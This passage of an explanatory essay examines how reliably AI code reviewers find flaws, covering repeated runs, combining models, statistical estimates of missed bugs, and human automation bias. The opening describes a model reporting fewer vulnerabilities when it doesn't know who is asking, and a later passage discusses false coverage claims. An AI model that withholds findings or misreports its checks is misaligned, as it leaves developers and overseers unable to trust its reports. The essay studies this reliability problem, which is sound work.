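In this invented example, the maintainer learns of 20 more vulnerabilities but only two more ordinary bugs, and the irrelevant sentence makes little difference. The model can therefore report many vulnerabilities that it leaves out when it doesn't know who is asking. The researcher should also submit repaired versions of the files. If the maintainer also receives more false claims about those, the framing may only have lowered the model's threshold for reporting.

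Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the model had noticed the missing vulnerabilities, because a framing can also change how carefully it searches. In *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), reviewers let fewer flaws through when instructed to act as security testers, possibly because they searched better. Written reasoning that named a vulnerability the report left out would be stronger evidence. Because natural examples are limited, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained models to behave this way so that researchers could study it (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

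## Repeated reviews and the flaws nobody found

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that misses a flaw in one review may find it in the next. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 the same review 100 times and measured how often this happened. He ran the test in May 2025, and o3 is now several generations old. Its success rates are out of date, but the test shows unusually clearly how repeating a review affects the chance of finding a flaw.

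The code came from the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and it contained a use-after-free that Heelan had found by hand. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines, told it to look for this type of flaw, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw eight times, concluded 66 times that the code had no bug, and made 28 false reports. (The published counts add up to 102.) A single run would probably have reported no bug, and a majority vote over all 100 runs would have given the same wrong answer.

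### How many runs it takes to find one flaw

Let p be the chance that one run finds the flaw, so that the chance of missing it is 1 − p. If n runs are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and therefore

P(at least one run finds the flaw) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p = 0.08, 27 runs give an 89.5% chance of finding the flaw and 28 runs give 90.3%. The table shows the number of runs needed for a 90% chance at each success rate Heelan measured.

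| Model and amount of code | Runs that found the flaw | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 | 76 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 | 230 |

These figures are rough. Eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from 3.5% to 15%, so the number of runs required could be between 15 and 65.

Repeated runs also produce more false reports. At o3's rate, 28 runs would produce about two true reports and eight false ones. The two true reports describe the same flaw, but the false ones may all differ, so someone sorting the results could have nine separate claims to check, with only one of them true. For the larger amount of code, Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. At that ratio, 230 runs would produce more than 100 false reports.

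Reading the reports was still worthwhile, because one of them described a second use-after-free that Heelan hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off.

### Why repeated runs find less than the formula predicts

The formula works for a single flaw with its own value of p. Using a model's average recall over many flaws as p can greatly overestimate how many flaws repeated runs will find. Suppose a model's recall is 50%. If it has a 50% chance of finding each flaw in each run, three runs will find 87.5% of them. If it always finds one half of the flaws and never finds the other half, it will find 50% however many times it runs.

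Real models fall between these extremes. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed over 18 months, then had models audit the code as it stood before the fixes. On average, one run of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the bugs. Five runs together found 26.7%, compared with the 58% they would find if every bug had a 15.9% chance of being found in each run.

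Switching to another model often doesn't help find bugs that repeated runs have missed. Paina and colleagues compared the results of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs with those of other models. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, but a 5% chance of finding one that they had all missed.

Maintainers also fix a different mix of bugs than models report. A missing branch for an input the software should support accounted for 18.0% of the maintainers' bugs but only 7.7% of the models' findings. For missing entries in lookup tables, the figures were 5.1% and 0.7%. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons were more common among the models' findings, at 18.5% compared with 9.9% of the maintainers' bugs. This resembles the earlier experiments in which models detected wrong content more readily than missing content, but there are other possible reasons. The models mostly read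 the code, while some of the maintainers' bugs show up only in a particular environment or on the screen.

### Keeping only the findings that repeat

A team can also use repeated runs to filter findings, by keeping only those that come back. Of the findings in one run, another run of the same model reported 63% for Muse Spark and 57% for Luna. On average, 7.0% of the findings in a single Luna run matched a bug that maintainers later fixed, compared with 10.5% of the findings that appeared in all ten runs. (Most of the others weren't false. A panel of models judged 84% of the unmatched findings they could settle, across nine models, to be real bugs.)

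Snyk (2026) found a sharper contrast when it ran five Claude setups five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. It used the output of its own commercial scanner, Snyk Code, as the answer key. Of the 158 findings that matched the key, counted separately for each setup, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in only one.

Part of this contrast comes from how findings were counted. A finding matched the key if it named the right type of flaw, whatever line it cited. But two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they also agreed on the file and line, so a model that reported the same type of flaw at line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next was counted as making two findings.

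Even a finding that every run repeats can be false. In one application, all 25 Claude runs reported SQL injection in a function that printed the query but never sent it to a database. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that wasn't in the key, but Snyk thinks it is probably a real flaw that its scanner missed.

Misses can be just as consistent. On the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort gave perfectly stable results, and all five runs missed every flaw in the answer key that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Five matching reports might reassure a team, but a sixth run would probably have missed the same flaws.

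### Adding a different model

On SecPRBench, the benchmark of real vulnerable changes, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 individually missed 21.9%, 23.8% and 25.3% of the 265 flaws. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same 0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 = 1.3% of the flaws, or between three and four, but they had 27 misses in common. The table extends this calculation to more models.

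| Models combined | Flaws all of them missed | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 58 | 58 |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 | 27 | 3.5 |
| The same three and Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 0.9 |
| All eight | 23 | 0.05 |

The three leading models together found 89.8% of the flaws, and adding the other five raised this to only 91.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other 23 flaws may have remained because they are unusually hard, because the models share training data, or because the judge was too strict or made the same mistake about each model's report. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also ran each model only once per change, so running one model again might have produced some of the gain they got from combining models.

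*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared those two options directly. The test used 30 pieces of work in Korean that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. The table shows how many errors different pairs of reviews found.

| First review | Second review | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, new conversation | Opus, another new conversation | 64 of 150 |
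| Opus, new conversation | GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 |
| Opus, in the conversation where it wrote the work | Opus, asked to look again in that conversation | 53 of 150 |

Replacing the second Opus review with one by GPT-5.4 added 21 errors to the number found, a gain of 14 percentage points (uncertainty range about 7 to 22). But the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Opus, rather than from using two different models. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair of one Opus and one GPT-5.4 review found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer to the mixed pair raised the total only from 85 to 87.

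The kind of work may also matter. With the same prompt, Opus had the higher F1 score on code (40.7% against 29.8%), while GPT-5.4 had the higher score on tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%). Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

The 14-point gain is also less certain than its margin of error suggests. Three sets of Opus reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published comparison uses one of the best combinations. A program matched findings to the planted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some of what Opus found. Song also couldn't check the Opus records against the model's original output.

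Evidence from everyday work is consistent with Song's main result. In Stone (2026), *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, a software team had two to four models review each of 18 pieces of work, mostly code, and a person then decided which findings were real. Of the 154 confirmed flaws, 87 were found by only one model and another 43 by two. One provider's models found 33.6% of the flaws on average, and two providers' models together found 57.1%.

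That jump probably overstates the value of a second provider. Most providers' models reviewed only part of the code, so adding a provider often meant adding reviews of code that the first hadn't reviewed. Stone's five providers together covered 100% of the flaws, but only because the answer key consisted almost entirely of flaws that the models had found, so it can't be used to count the flaws that every model missed.

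### Estimating the total from the overlap

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of unseen flaws from how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Biologists use it to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 flaws in some code, reviewer B finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. B found 12 of A's 20 flaws, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the flaws A missed, B's 15 flaws are 60% of the total, so the total is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25. In general,

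estimated total = flaws A found × flaws B found ÷ flaws both found = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

A and B found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different flaws between them, so the estimate is that two remain.

If the code also contains ten logic errors that neither reviewer can recognize, A still finds 20 flaws and B finds 15, with 12 in common. The estimate is still 25, but the true total is 35, and 12 flaws remain undetected.

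The estimate can be too low even if reviewers have some chance of finding every flaw. Imagine 20 easy flaws that each reviewer finds 90% of the time and 20 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 18 easy flaws and two hard ones. About 16 of these are the same flaws, nearly all easy. The formula then gives about 24 flaws, when there are 40. Because A's findings are mostly easy flaws, the share of them that B also finds is higher than the share of all flaws that B finds.

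Tests with an answer key show how large the error can be. The table shows the formula applied to counts from SecPRBench and Song's test.

| Reviewers | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 202 and 148 | 144 | 2 | 59 of 265 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in a general harness and in Defending Code | 192 and 212 | 181 | 2 | 37 of 260 |
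| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 56 and 64 | 35 | 17 | 65 of 150 |

The reviewers in the first two rows are closely related, which probably makes their overlap unusually large. Those in the third row are models from different companies, and they do better but still miss nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if A looks mainly for memory errors and B for missing permission checks, because they will share few findings. It also happens if they describe one flaw so differently that nobody recognizes the match, or if they report false flaws that nobody removes.

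*Context Engineering* (2026) applies the method to a real AI review, and shows how it can fail when there is no overlap. One reviewer had found nothing and ChatGPT had found 12 problems. The ordinary formula would divide by zero, so the paper uses a common correction that adds one to each count:

(0 + 1) × (12 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) − 1 = 12

The correction would have given 12 however many flaws remained, because a reviewer who found nothing provides no evidence of what share of the flaws ChatGPT caught. The estimate therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT found everything, although that is its literal meaning.

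A related method counts the findings that have appeared only once. According to *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), if users encounter defects n times and s of the defects appear exactly once, s ÷ n is on average at least as high as the chance that the next encounter involves a new defect. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance was 27.7%.

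The same calculation could suggest whether another AI review of the same work is likely to find something new. It can't count flaws that the model never reports, because they have no chance of appearing in the next run either. A small chance that an ordinary user will encounter a flaw is also weak evidence of security, since attackers deliberately look for flaws.

Paina and colleagues project how many more bugs maintainers will fix, instead of relying on overlap between reviewers. From the pace of the first 2,457 fixes, they estimate that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the bugs in the original code within five years, and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. So even a key built from 18 months of fixes may contain only a quarter to a third of the bugs that would be fixed within a decade. The ten-year estimate varies widely depending on the curve they fit.

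### Checking a sample of what the reviewer passed

Lawyers use a more direct method called an *elusion test*. In a large lawsuit, software may sort millions of documents and discard those it classifies as irrelevant. People then read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate what share of them are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this share *elusion*.

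Finding out how much the software missed requires checking the items it discarded. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that checking only the selected items, however many there are, can't put a useful limit on what was missed. The selected items would look the same even if every discarded item were relevant.

For code, the discarded pile could be the functions in which an AI reviewer reported no flaws. Suppose there are 10,000 of these. A security expert carefully checks a random sample of 300 and finds flaws in three. The elusion is 3 ÷ 300 = 1%, which suggests that about 100 of the 10,000 are flawed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 290 flawed functions.

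That may sound precise, but the resulting range for recall is wide. Suppose the AI reviewer had correctly reported flaws in 200 other functions.

| Flawed functions missed | Recall |
|---|---|
| 20 | 200 ÷ 220 = 91% |
| 100 | 200 ÷ 300 = 67% |
| 290 | 200 ÷ 490 = 41% |

Lawyers have run into the same problem. Many settled on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of at most two percentage points. In a pile of a million documents, that margin could amount to 20,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately such samples can measure recall. The choice of confidence interval also matters. Webber (2012) compares several in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite his finding that a standard approximation performs poorly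 for recall.

If the expert finds no flaws in the sample, the missed share could still be above zero. With n checks and no flaws found, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 300 checks this is 0.99%, so as many as 99 of the 10,000 functions could still be flawed. Ruling out even ten flawed functions would take about 2,600 clean checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without further assumptions, choosing the functions more cleverly cannot greatly reduce the number of checks. That number must grow roughly in proportion to the total number of functions divided by the number of flawed ones the team wants to rule out.

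At half an hour per function, even the 300 checks would take 150 hours. The team also can't reuse them to measure a changed reviewer. If it rewrites the prompt to catch the three missed flaws, it needs a new random sample, because it used the old one to design the new prompt.

The calculation also assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. If the expert catches only half of the flaws in the sampled functions, the three discoveries suggest about 200 missed flaws rather than 100. If the expert is another AI model that misses the same kinds of flaws, it may find none in the sample, and the resulting upper limit on missed flaws would be reassuring but meaningless. Checking a sample is harder for code than for legal documents because a flaw may depend on several functions that each look sound when read alone.

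Nobody appears to have published an elusion test of an AI code reviewer. The method would be easiest to use for a narrow type of flaw with a reliable test, such as missing ownership checks. Suppose a reviewer passes 280 endpoints. A tester uses two customer accounts to try 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds no missing check. At 95% confidence, at most 12 of the 280 lack a working check. But if each test takes five minutes, the team could test all 280 in about 23 hours and wouldn't need an estimate.

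## What a report without findings tells its reader

Few teams will recheck a random sample of the code that an AI reviewer passed, so most programmers have only the report. If it is empty, how much less they should worry depends on how often the reviewer returns an empty report on flawed code and how often on sound code. If the two rates are equal, an empty report is no evidence either way.

### How far an empty report should lower suspicion

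Bayes' rule gives the probability that code has a flaw after an empty report. In it, P(empty | flaw) is the chance of an empty report when the code has a flaw.

P(flaw | empty) = P(empty | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ [P(empty | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(empty | no flaw) × P(no flaw)]

All 265 original changes in SecPRBench contain a known vulnerability, so the benchmark can be used to measure how often a reviewer returns an empty report on a vulnerable change. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 returned six empty reports on these changes (2.3%) and GPT-5.6 sol returned 41 (15.5%). The calculation here also assumes that 5% of changes are vulnerable and that half of the sound ones get an empty report.

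Out of 10,000 changes, 500 would then be vulnerable and 9,500 sound, and 4,750 of the sound ones would get an empty report. Opus would also return an empty report on about 11 of the vulnerable changes, and GPT-5.6 sol on about 77. The chance that a change with an empty report is vulnerable is therefore

- Claude Opus 5.5: 11 ÷ (11 + 4,750) = 0.2%
- GPT-5.6 sol: 77 ÷ (77 + 4,750) = 1.6%

Both are well below the original 5%, so under these assumptions an empty report from either model is good news. But six empty reports are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the figure for Opus could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.5%.

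### Why the figures don't carry over to ordinary pull requests

The remaining probability depends heavily on the starting probability, which is higher for a change to a login page than for a corrected spelling mistake. If 20% of changes were vulnerable instead of 5%, the remaining probability would be 1.1% for Opus and 7.2% for GPT-5.6 sol.

The assumption about sound changes also matters, and SecPRBench's repaired changes allow a rough check on it. The table uses the repaired changes in place of sound ones and again assumes that 5% of changes are vulnerable.

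| Model | Empty reports on vulnerable changes | Empty reports on repaired changes | Chance of a flaw after an empty report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 1 of 265 (0.4%) | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 265 (2.3%) | 14.7% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 5 of 265 (1.9%) | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-6 sol | 14 of 265 (5.3%) | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 41 of 265 (15.5%) | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 of 265 (3.0%) | 7.2% | 2.2% |
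| GPT-6 luna | 42 of 265 (15.8%) | 36.6% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53 of 265 (20.0%) | 24.2% | 4.2% |

The figure for Opus more than triples, because Opus also reported something on most of the repaired changes. An empty report from MiniMax M3 barely lowers the probability. Claude Sonnet 5 returned far fewer empty reports on vulnerable changes than GPT-6 luna, but its empty reports are no more reassuring, because it also rarely returned them on repaired code.

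Repaired changes are still a poor substitute for ordinary sound ones. They all touch code where a vulnerability once arose, and they may contain other flaws. They are also fairly large. The median vulnerable change in SecPRBench has 173 added or deleted lines, and the repaired versions are similar in size. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's reviewer had findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, but only 31% of those with fewer than 50. Most small changes therefore get an empty report. Small changes probably contain fewer flaws, but these figures don't show how many of the empty reports were right.

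The instructions to the reviewer also affect how often it returns an empty report. Yang and colleagues told the five models that ran in Claude Code, including Opus, to report every plausible failure and state any uncertainty, which probably made empty reports rarer. The GPT models had a different prompt and harness, so the gap between Opus and GPT-5.6 sol may come partly from those differences.

Commercial reviewers may be set up to comment less. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026) reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, and gives the principle as "Silence is better than noise." That 29% is the denominator in Bayes' rule for calculating the chance that a change has a flaw when Copilot makes no comment. A programmer would also need to know how often Copilot makes no comment on flawed changes, and GitHub doesn't give that figure.

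### Misses behind a list of findings

Most misses occur in reviews that do report something. Of the 69 vulnerabilities that Opus missed, 63 were in changes on which it reported something else, either a misdiagnosis or an unrelated problem. For GLM 5.3 the count was 66 of 67.

The next table returns to the 10,000 imaginary changes and the first set of assumptions, and shows where Opus's misses would be.

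| Opus's report | Sound changes | Vulnerable, flaw identified | Vulnerable, flaw missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4,750 | 0 | 11 |
| With findings | 4,750 | 370 | 119 |

If developers repaired every flaw that Opus correctly identifies and then merged everything, 119 of the 5,239 changes with findings (2.3%) would still be vulnerable. That rate is about ten times the 0.2% for changes with an empty report. The gap is smaller when the repaired changes are used in place of sound ones, at 1.4% against 0.8%.

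On these figures, a developer should worry more about a change that drew five comments than about one that drew none, even after resolving all five. Findings are a sign that the code was more likely to have a flaw in the first place, and resolving them removes only the flaws that the reviewer identified. The developer will probably worry less about the change with comments, because working through them may make the review feel thorough.

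### What people do when an aid gives no warning

Research on people who work with automated aids began well before language models. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an aid instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and *omission errors*, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert. "Omission" has a different sense here, because the reader of the report makes the error rather than the reviewer.

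*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people performed on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better.

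In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested two remedies: having people work in pairs and training them about automation bias. Two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to overlook a problem that the aid hadn't indicated. Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because a missing alert, like a missing finding, gives even a wary person nothing to check.

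Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that people miss things for several different reasons when an alerting system gives no alert, and that training or new procedures don't address all of them. They say the word "over-reliance" can therefore mislead. Laziness alone is also too simple an explanation. Some reliance is reasonable, because an empty report from a good reviewer does make a flaw less likely, but readers go wrong when they give it too much weight.

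Programmers may make the same inference about code. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer in industry, one survey respondent worried that colleagues would ignore problems because they would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

### An experiment on AI-assisted code review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI review changes what a human reviewer finds. They planted 48 flaws in 12 small Java and Python programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs. 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, wrote 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, a third started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and a third started from a review that covered every planted flaw. The researchers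 wrote this last kind themselves but presented it as AI output.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the supplied review (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted flaws in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
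| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The developers who started with ChatGPT's review reported more issues but no more of the planted flaws. If they had kept everything ChatGPT found and caught half of what it missed, they would have reached about 71%. That comparison may be unfair, because the flaws ChatGPT missed may also be harder for people to find. One of those flaws was a serious bug in which a program used base 8 instead of 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

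Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted flaws averaged 2.2 and the additional issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6, so the longer reviews mostly added minor complaints.

The last row of the table suggests why the AI review didn't help more. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in all three groups, but developers who had an AI review tended to comment on the lines it had marked, so their reviews overlapped more with each other. They also added fewer issues of their own, about 4.7 per review compared with 7.7 for those who started without a review. Some of that drop is expected, because the supplied review already contained issues they would have found anyway.

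Developers with an AI review took about as long as developers without one and were no more confident in the result. They seem to have spent their time checking the AI's comments and the code near them, rather than skipping the work because a machine had done it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments, but they did not test this.

The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted flaw was almost zero, but the experiment was small, and the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to doubling them. ChatGPT's reviews listed an average of 8.8 issues and the complete reviews listed 4.0, so the study is about what people overlook when they have a list of findings. It doesn't show how they respond to an empty report.

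### Later evidence

No later controlled experiment appears to have repeated the test with current AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, still relies on a controlled study with these results to warn against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of automation bias as future work.

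The newer evidence is less direct. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, and the AI-written changes didn't get smaller. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents' code may have improved in ways that size doesn't capture. In an experiment described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 385 developers accepted or rejected code revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. Both studies concern trust in an AI author, which may differ from trust in an AI reviewer.

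In a survey of developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. They had found helpful ways to deal with the other severe challenges they reported, such as imprecise comments, but not with this one.

### Coverage statements

A reviewer can make an empty report more useful by adding a *coverage statement*, which lists what it examined, what it checked for and what it did not check. Suppose a programmer has repaired the SQL injection in `get_invoice` but still hasn't added the ownership check. The report might read:

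> I found no vulnerabilities in lines 1 to 4 of `get_invoice`. I checked for SQL injection, and both queries use placeholders. I did not check whether the customer owns the invoice, because the code that calls `get_invoice` was not available.

The last entry gives the programmer something to do and limits what anyone can conclude from the report. If 1% of such functions lack an ownership check and the reviewer never looked for one, then by Bayes' rule the chance that this function lacks it is still about 1%, however good the reviewer is at finding SQL injection.

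Some products already provide part of this. In its sample instructions for a security review, OpenAI tells a model with no findings to summarize the sensitive parts of the code it reviewed and any gaps. OpenAI also advises users of its Codex Security product to read the list of reviewed and deferred areas before the findings. According to the guide *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*, the tool also writes a separate coverage file that records what it excluded.

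A list of reviewed files doesn't tell the reader enough about a review. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave an early version of Copilot's reviewer collections of code with known vulnerabilities. On a version of the network tool Wireshark with many memory errors, Copilot said it had reviewed 878 of 898 files and made no comments. On another application, it said it had reviewed 46 of 50 files and again made no comments. When asked to review that application a second time, it reported the same count but made seven comments, so a reader could not tell from the count that the two reviews had differed.

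The list of files that Copilot had not reviewed was more informative. For a collection of insecure Android apps, it included `AndroidManifest.xml`, the file that sets an app's permissions, and noted that Copilot didn't support the language. A developer who read that line would know to check the file some other way. When Amro and Alalfi asked Copilot's chat feature about the same file, it found vulnerabilities.

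With current models, a list of opened files would probably look just as complete when the review missed a flaw as when it found one, since SecPRBench's reviewers nearly always opened a relevant file even when they missed the flaw. A useful coverage statement therefore has to name the checks as well as the files, and ideally cite the line that settles each check so that a reader can confirm it. Software can record which files a model opened, but that record can't prove that the model considered who owns an invoice. If the model writes "ownership checked" without having checked, the coverage statement adds a false claim to the omission. The "not checked" entry can include only the gaps the model has thought of.

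No published study appears to measure how often AI reviewers' coverage statements are accurate, or whether the statements lead readers to find more flaws. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* leaves to future research the closely related question of which kinds of evidence, such as validation logs, improve people's reviews of AI-written code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites the nearest result, which is discouraging. In an experiment with 76 participants, a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an insecure method, and warnings did not overcome people's reliance on it. But a warning that an assistant may be wrong is much vaguer than a note that nobody has checked who owns the invoice. To test whether the specific note works better, researchers could give developers the same flawed code with either an empty report or a coverage statement, and count how many find the flaw. Some of the statements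 should be wrong, because a detailed but false one could reassure developers more than an empty report would.
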